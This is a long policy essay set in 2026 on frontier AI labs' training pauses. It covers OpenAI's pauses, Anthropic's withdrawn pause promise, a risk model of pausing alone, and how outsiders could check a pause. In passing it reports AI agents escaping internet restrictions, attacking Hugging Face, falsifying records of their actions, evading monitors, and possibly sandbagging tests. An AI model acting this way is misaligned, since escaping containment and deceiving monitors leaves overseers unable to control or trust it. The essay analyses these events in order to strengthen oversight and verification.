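The August requirements proved inadequate within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

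This second pause came closer than the first to a well-designed commitment. OpenAI defined its scope broadly and said it would end once the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own systems again to look for others. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's reasoning. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption turned out to be false, the argument for continuing no longer held. OpenAI also decided never to resume training that model, even though its reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour.

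The people responsible for stopping the run took longer than the August targets implied. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was one of the highest priority, this was five times as long as OpenAI had allowed for deciding whether to pause.

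The company has since built a central system, called Control Room, that can stop any research workload within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a model must get permission from the system before it produces output. If Control Room breaks down, the models it covers stop until it works again. The system removes most of the mechanical delay in stopping a workload. It doesn't help if staff are unsure whether to order a stop, although the AI monitor that watches each frontier training run can also order one.

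Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access for the models. Both this pause and the two-week stop in the summer followed a failure of containment. This pause did not begin because a model had crossed a capability threshold, and the summer stop most likely didn't either. OpenAI had spent years defining dangerous capabilities, but it stopped large amounts of training because of an actual escape.

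### How supporters and critics read the pause

In OpenAI's favour, it did slow down. Axios said this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models because of cyber concerns. OpenAI acted on a suspicion before it had proof, disclosed it within a day, and accepted the cost and delay to its research. No law appears to have required this. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to raise standards and prepare for similar models elsewhere. OpenAI also told reporters that the new measures were more than a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

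That last claim is only partly convincing. The monitoring and alignment work goes well beyond fixing the sandbox that failed. But OpenAI had known since at least 2025 that it would need safeguards for training Critical models, and it introduced most of them in the weeks after its agents broke into another company.

Critics can also point out that OpenAI set the requirements, judged whether it had met them and decided when to restart. The September escape suggests that its judgement in August was too optimistic. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company with candour about its later models but doubts that its safeguards would be enough "if it mattered most". He worries most that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, when GPT-6 Astra was already harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a serious problem for a rule that lets training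 continue as long as monitoring works. Each new model would need better monitors than the last, and OpenAI would have to notice when the monitors were no longer good enough.

Another complaint is that OpenAI paused alone. No rival announced a similar pause in August. Anthropic says in its current policy that the world could end up less safe if one developer pauses while others with weaker protections continue. The August pause offers little support for this concern. OpenAI released its most capable model less than a month after the warning, so a short pause evidently didn't keep it from competing. A pause of many months would be a harder test, which OpenAI has not yet faced.

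OpenAI says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards so that companies that take more precautions would not fall behind for doing so.

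## Competition and Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic had acted on the same worry about rivals before OpenAI's first pause. On 24 February 2026, it replaced a policy that committed it to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that a company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe.

### The promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and a model that became dangerous enough needed the safeguards of the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures. The pause was implicit because it followed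 from the policy's other rules, under which Anthropic could not train a model that needed safeguards it didn't have.

The first version was also unusually specific about testing. Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months and keep a sixfold buffer in scale between a model that passed and one that might be dangerous. It dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The company also lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. But it kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

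Under both versions, Anthropic would normally stop, but each allowed an exception. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the 2024 version made a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

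Two changes in 2025 made the promise less demanding. In March, Anthropic abandoned a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below, so the higher levels stayed mostly undefined. In May, it widened the range of insiders whom its ASL-3 security did not have to stop from stealing model weights, and it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month. Anthropic reasonably argued that the biological threats behind ASL-3 were more likely to come from many users getting past a model's safeguards than from stolen weights. Still, the promise to pause depended on a standard that the company could revise just before having to meet it.

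### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safeguards Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Older versions had combined the two. The recommendations are much stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that a developer whose AI can automate research make a strong case that using the model or stealing its weights won't make anyone, including teams backed by the most capable states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that capability level is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and improve its testing.

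Anthropic's own plans are looser than its old rules. It publishes its detailed goals in a separate roadmap and describes them as public goals it will grade itself against, rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risk.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old trigger as binary, since Anthropic would stop training at a threshold unless it was sure the model was safe. A board member wrote that the new approach avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A pause commitment has a similar purpose, which is to make a company stop training even when it has more to lose by stopping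 than it did when it made the commitment.

### What remains in the latest version

The current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its only remaining promises to delay are in its appendix on competitors. They cover both development and deployment, so they can apply to a training run, but each depends on what other companies are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
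|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
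| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for similar or less cost or effort | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing specific | No |

The last row, which is not in the appendix, describes the situation Anthropic is most likely to face. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless "soon" means within weeks, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up. The second promise is also fragile, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it.

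Both promises to delay also depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic defines only by a model's effect on research. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by a misaligned model and for automated research, but a model can qualify as highly capable only by reaching the last. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. A Claude model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra would not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

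Anthropic writes that in any other situation it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It added this in April, after readers found version 3.0 unclear on the point. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but any company has that freedom, with or without a policy.

The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to privately use rivals as an excuse for going ahead. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. When an argument about rivals plays a major role in the report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's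 public mission, must approve it too. The independence of that check depends on who controls the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Anthropic's reasons

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides the general worry about rivals.

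Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory study to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that a stronger model is available by the time they finish. Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway in these cases, but its doubts made it harder to persuade other companies or governments to act.

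Anthropic had also expected governments to respond as models became more dangerous, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Several jurisdictions had begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic counted as a success, but federal discussion of safety had made little progress.

Some safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

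The argument about security is the strongest of the three. A company that promises to pause until it meets an impossible standard has promised to pause indefinitely, perhaps without realising it. Uncertainty about thresholds is a weaker reason to withdraw a pause commitment. Anthropic had already dealt with it by applying safeguards whenever it could not rule out danger, and a company can use the same rule to decide when to pause.

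Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It could also have kept the promise to pause and changed only the security standard, or relied on its existing exception for reckless rivals. Its announcement discusses neither option.

The timing is also awkward for Anthropic, because it withdrew the promise at about the time the promise was starting to matter. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first of its thresholds for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. Doing so was more honest than waiting and then breaking the rule.

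### Whether people had relied on the promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this makes it harder to trust Anthropic and harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate. He reports that some observers now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless.

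Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original promise, was one of the main advocates of the change. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals. The disagreement is partly about whether the policy was meant to be fixed. Anthropic had always called it a living document that would change. The February change mattered little to people who read it that way, but it removed the main reason to believe in the policy for those who had taken the pause as a fixed limit.

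Anthropic had encouraged its staff to treat the policy as binding. It says it wanted the policy to make them treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and that this worked. In October 2024, it publicly listed minor breaches of the policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late. Reporting such a small delay gave the impression that Anthropic took its larger promises at least as seriously.

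Amodei also writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't name the pause promise among these practices, and nobody has counted how many employees joined because of it. But if responsible practices help a company recruit, the company benefits from its promises before it has to keep them.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

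OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows for reckless rivals, although it keeps the promise to halt. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area. It can do so only under three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
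- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause concerns the level of safeguards and doesn't mention stopping, so it doesn't directly cancel a halt. But a halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so lowering that standard would end the halt sooner. Because OpenAI has not published a Critical standard, outsiders would find it hard to tell how much OpenAI had lowered it.

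OpenAI can easily stay more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards, so in that case the first condition is the important one. OpenAI decides for itself whether that condition is met, but it has to identify an actual system that somebody else has built. Fear that a rival might soon catch up isn't enough. Under Anthropic's current policy, the possibility that a rival might soon catch up removes the duty to delay, unless Anthropic has clear evidence against it.

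### When pausing alone reduces risk

Anthropic's central argument is that if one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on the best AI models. A simple model shows when these effects would make pausing a mistake.

Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe from the company's own model if the company continues now, and *s* the risk from that model if the company waits until its safeguards are ready. Let *d* be the extra risk if a rival takes the lead while the company waits. The risk that rivals pose in any case is the same whether the company continues or waits, so it can be left out.

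risk if the company continues = a

risk if the company pauses = s + d

Pausing helps only if the safeguards remove more risk (a − s) than the rival's lead adds (d).

Suppose a = 2%, s = 0.5% and d = 1%. Continuing carries a risk of 2% and pausing a risk of 1.5%, so the pause cuts risk by half a percentage point. If d is 2% instead, pausing carries a risk of 2.5%, half a point more than continuing. The two risks are equal when d is 1.5%.

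A rival gains more from a long pause than from a short one. If *d* grows by 0.25 percentage points each week, a four-week pause gives *d* = 1% and is worthwhile, while an eight-week pause gives *d* = 2% and is not. A company that prepares its safeguards in advance can pause for less time, so pausing is worthwhile in more situations. The argument against pausing unilaterally is much stronger for a year-long pause than for a month-long one.

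A commenter defending Anthropic on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests that things might have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. On those numbers, stopping alone would be a bad bet. But this holds only if a company that stops gives up the lead for good, and a pause of a few weeks need not have that effect.

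### Why the rival's contribution is hard to estimate

To estimate *d*, a company must multiply two numbers it can't measure. One is the chance that the pause lets a rival take the lead, and the other is how much more dangerous the world would then be. If the chance is 20% and the rival's lead would add five percentage points of risk, *d* is 1%. If the chance is 40%, *d* is 2%, and the answer in the example above reverses. Few people could say confidently which chance is closer to the truth.

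A company knows its rivals mainly by the models they release, and their best models may be unreleased. It also can't see most of their internal safeguards. The evidence from 2026 suggests that short delays set a company back but aren't decisive. OpenAI released Astra within a month of its warning about the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic could keep training while it delayed the release. A four-month halt to training might have set it back further.

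Anthropic also has an interest in a high estimate of *d*, which would permit it to continue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its stock market filing that using AI to improve AI is the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments make a long pause very expensive for the company, regardless of how the pause affects the risk to everyone else.

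The bias can be sincere. Amodei says he and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they thought they could lower overall risk by building AI more carefully than it would otherwise be built. People who believe this will tend to see a rival's lead as dangerous. OpenAI's leaders may sincerely see a lead by Anthropic the same way. If each company is sure the other is reckless, both will find reasons to continue training.

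The same numbers show what they lose by doing so. Take two companies, each with a = 2% and s = 0.5%, and suppose that whichever continues alone gains a lead that adds 2%. (Adding the risks together is accurate enough when they are this small.)

| | Company B continues | Company B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A continues** | 2 + 2 = 4% | 2 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.5% |
| **Company A pauses** | 0.5 + 2 + 2 = 4.5% | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1% |

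If B continues, A makes matters slightly worse by pausing. But if B pauses, A should pause too, and both do far better than if both had continued. On these numbers, Anthropic is right about pausing alone, but its argument supports a promise to pause if others do. The second promise in its appendix is similar, but applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor. Commercial pressure makes cooperation harder than it looks in the table, because a company that continues alone may earn a lot of money even as total risk rises.

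### What the model leaves out

Anthropic's history suggests that rivals respond to what one company does, but the calculation assumes they would carry on regardless of a pause. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top", and writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. If a public pause led even one major rival to pause or improve its safeguards, *d* could be much smaller than it looked beforehand.

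Withdrawing a promise may also influence rivals. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Meta replaced its explicit promise to stop development about two months after Anthropic withdrew its own, although there is no evidence that Anthropic's decision led to Meta's.

A leading company also speeds up its rivals by giving them a target to catch up to. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A leader that paused might relieve some of that pressure. If so, rivals would progress more slowly during the pause than their recent record suggests, and *d* could conceivably be negative.

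Other omissions favour continuing. A company at the frontier can study the most dangerous models first, warn governments about them and publish safety methods that others use. It may lose some of this influence if it falls behind, and the loss could last much longer than the pause. That loss should count towards *d*, but it is even harder to estimate than a rival's chance of taking the lead.

### The threshold statement of 10 November

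On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without much help from AI. In that case, the acceleration must plausibly result from automated research and seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

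The doubling refers to the rate of progress. For example, suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power as the year before and uses it three times as efficiently, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale. At twice that rate, the company would make two years of progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase.

Anthropic has repeatedly revised this definition. In version 3.0, "doubling" could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, and the second is easier to reach. Anthropic specified in April that it meant progress. In July it added that the threshold would not apply if progress was steady or slowing overall, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company says it is trying to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this difficult to define.

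Anthropic's threshold requires only a twofold acceleration, observed or expected, so it takes effect earlier than OpenAI's sign of Critical self-improvement, a fivefold acceleration lasting several months. The expectation mattered in November, when Anthropic said it had based its conclusion on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

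In the 2025 policy, the most serious research threshold would have required stronger security, and the company would have had to pause if it couldn't provide it. The current policy requires much less:

- Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer examine a Risk Report that covers a highly capable model, if the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The reviewer must see an almost complete version and may publish criticism.
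- Anthropic plans to carry out the security research, record-keeping, alignment tests and attacks on its own safeguards that it lists for this level.
- Anthropic must delay development only if one of the two conditions about competitors applies.

Probably neither condition applied. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High for self-improvement, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same point. It also probably lacked strong evidence that every competitor could show its models were safe. The duty to seek outside review depends on whether a current model counts as highly capable, which is unclear when the company bases its finding on future models.

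### The pretraining delay

Twenty days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to hold its next generation of models to higher security and alignment standards than it had at the time. He said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had led to the decision. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

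*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" before the announcement, among the risks it listed for investors in its filing of 26 October. So the threshold statement can't have prompted the delay, though the same acceleration may have led to both.

According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and began replacing outside software with its own. This is a good use of a pause, since a company can't undo the theft of its model's weights.

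UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the pause, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic did not announce that it would stop RL. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, but techtrenches.dev describes a narrower hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse.

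Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It may use the model for safety research immediately, so its own staff have to decide whether a project is safety or capabilities research.

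Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects a larger effect from the waiting period, which would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement. Both men could be right, because they measure different things. A company can lose six weeks on its next large model while its researchers keep finding better methods, which shorten later training. Lifland's estimate is a good reason not to treat the delay as a slowdown of AI in general, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic's weights will be safer in January.

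Investors didn't seem to think the delay would seriously hurt Anthropic. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. But an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy shares, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay and slightly better evidence that they weren't worried about it.

### How the delay differs from a promised pause

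Anthropic delayed its run alone, nine months after saying it could not promise to do so. The two positions are consistent if the company thinks the safeguards gained in six weeks outweigh the ground lost to rivals. But the decision weakens any claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop.

The 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to pause after a particular finding. For models that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic had also published the standard it would have to meet to end the pause, though it had left the standards for higher levels largely undefined. For its November 2026 delay, the company chose the trigger, the date and the standard itself, and did not define the standard precisely enough for outsiders to apply it. Starting pretraining in January with the security work half finished would break no rule. Anthropic could also cancel the delay at any time if a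 rival pulled ahead.

Rivals therefore can't base their plans on such a delay. A promise would tell another company in advance what Anthropic would do, which might persuade it to stop under the same conditions. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, on earlier temporary slowdowns. He called them a good first step, but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

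One advantage of a discretionary delay is that a company can order it for reasons not written into its policy. Anthropic delayed a training run because of weaknesses in its security and alignment, without waiting for a dangerous test result. By contrast, when the company listed the successes of its old policy, it mentioned the safeguards it had built and the rivals it had influenced, but no paused training run.

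Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been about to use its computing power for later stages anyway. Only the company knows when the run would otherwise have started. The techtrenches.dev commentary concludes that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a stock market filing carries legal risk, but notes that the dates come entirely from Anthropic.

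Amodei has kept one unconditional statement, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would recognise this in time, or why it would then stop. Under its old policy, Anthropic had at least tried to address the first concern by setting tests and thresholds before it knew the results.

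## How outsiders could check that a company has paused

Outsiders can't see whether a training run is still going, so nearly everything the public knows about the pauses of 2026 came from the companies that paused. To verify a pause, an outside checker would have to confirm four claims:

- The company was honest about whether its model had reached the threshold.
- The run that the company named has stopped.
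- The run's computing power did not go to equivalent training elsewhere in the company.
- The company met its own condition before it resumed.

### Whether the threshold finding was honest

A company can avoid a pause by concluding that its model is below the threshold. Outside checkers therefore need access before the company announces a pause, and they have to examine findings that a model is safe at least as closely as findings that it is dangerous.

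Test results are the main evidence, but low scores may only reflect weak testing. The checker should therefore read the test transcripts and repeat some tests on the same checkpoint. Even then, if the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), both the company and the checker could underestimate its capabilities.

Board papers and internal drafts can show what executives believed when they made a public statement. If a draft describes a threshold as plausibly crossed and the published version describes it as not crossed, someone should explain the change. But managers write board papers, often as short summaries, and people can settle the most sensitive points in conversation without writing them down.

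### Whether the run stopped

Companies with large clusters use a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs and logs when each job starts and ends. The checker can compare the scheduler's log with the training run's checkpoint history. If the run saved a checkpoint every six hours until 3 March and none afterwards, it probably stopped that day.

Both records would look the same if staff copied the last checkpoint and continued training under another name. Staff with enough access could also edit the logs, and a capable model might be able to as well. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and advised companies to treat the tools that log their systems' actions as critical to security. Agents in the Hugging Face attack had already falsified parts of the record of their actions.

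A cryptographic hash would make it harder for a company to secretly keep training a model during a pause and then resume from the updated version. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. The company could give the checker the hash of the last checkpoint when the pause begins, without revealing the weights. When training resumes, the checker confirms that the run starts from a file with the same hash. A match shows that the file hasn't been trained further, but someone could still have trained a copy, so the checker also has to find out what the company's chips were doing during the pause.

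### Accounting for 30% of a cluster

Suppose a company with 100,000 chips reports that it has stopped a training run that used 30,000 of them. Two weeks later, the scheduler's log records the following for those 30,000 chips.

| Reported use | Chips | What the checker would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 9,000 | Electricity use |
| Serving existing models to customers | 8,000 | Whether customer traffic rose by a matching amount |
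| Safety tests on the paused model | 5,000 | Whether any job changed the model's weights |
| Small experiments | 5,000 | The size and purpose of each one |
| Training another model | 3,000 | Its starting checkpoint and its test scores |

Electricity use is a good check on whether chips are idle because the meter may belong to a utility, which has no reason to help the company. Suppose a busy chip uses 1 kilowatt, including cooling, and an idle one uses 0.2. If 9,000 chips are idle and 91,000 are busy, the cluster should draw 92.8 megawatts. If the meter shows 98 megawatts, about 6,500 of those 9,000 chips were working (5,200 extra kilowatts ÷ 0.8 per chip).

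Power records can't show what a busy chip was doing. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from serving customers, because both consist mostly of running a model. If a company says it has needed another 8,000 chips to serve customers since the pause began, but customer traffic hasn't risen, the checker should ask why.

The 3,000 chips training another model may deserve the most attention, although they supply only a tenth of the computing power the paused run used. If that model began as a copy of the paused one, the company has continued the run at a slower pace, but if it is a small model for translating documents, the training is probably harmless.

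A checker who traced only the freed chips could miss a new frontier run, because the company could move customer workloads onto those chips and train on the ones that used to serve customers. The checker therefore needs the log for all 100,000 chips, from before and after the pause, to see whether frontier training fell by roughly 30,000 chips company-wide. The log doesn't cover chips the company rents elsewhere, so the checker would also want the company's contracts and invoices from cloud providers. Detecting an entire cluster that a company was determined to hide would be harder, and closer to the problem governments face in monitoring data centres abroad.

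### Whether the company met its resumption condition

Outsiders can confirm that a company has met its conditions for restarting training only if the company has written them down clearly. When OpenAI restarted its largest RL run in August, an outsider could have tested whether the new sandboxes kept a model off the internet. But nobody could have confirmed that OpenAI had met its vaguer requirement for more evidence of alignment.

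For safeguards, the most useful evidence is a serious attempt to break them. METR and Redwood Research each had one employee spend three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR announced in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. Better monitoring was one of OpenAI's conditions for resuming work in August, so there is a good case for ordering this kind of test before a restart. A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the testers may have run out of time. It is also weak evidence if the company has them attack its best-protected cluster and then resumes training on another.

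### Embedded evaluators

Someone already working inside the company could collect this evidence much faster than an investigator who arrives after a pause has begun. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same.

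Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

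These terms would allow most of the checks needed to verify a pause, but they exclude customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The exclusion for legal advice could matter a lot, because a company might well discuss with its lawyers whether a model has crossed a threshold and what its policy then requires. Without architectural details, METR might find it harder to judge whether another run was equivalent to the paused one, although test scores and compute records would help.

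Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR has the top one. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Six people are also a very small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that the banking comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who are rotated. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with documents. This is a strong objection to calling the arrangement an audit of the whole company, but a weaker one to using it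 to check a pause, because six people with complete records could probably trace one training run's chips if they put other work aside. The more important difference from banking may be that bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

### What OpenAI granted

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

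- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, with access to the relevant checkpoints, records of what the model did, and monitoring data.
- Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
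- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's access to a large training run is close to what someone checking a pause would need. But thezvi complains that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and the company limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking that was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal, and anyone verifying a pause would have to do it.

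OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and as a way of meeting its commitments under a White House accord, so broader access may follow. It has some reason to be careful about access, since evaluators with full access could leak what they see, and attackers may target them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

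The evaluators' independence has limits too. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The companies also choose their evaluators. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies had influenced the project's design. For example, it let participants withdraw silently. If a checker of a pause did the same, a company that had broken its promise could withdraw before the public learned anything.

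### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn inside a frontier company. The work began before the embedded team's and was separate from it. It assessed the speed of Anthropic's research, not a pause, but METR needed many of the same records that outsiders would need to check a pause.

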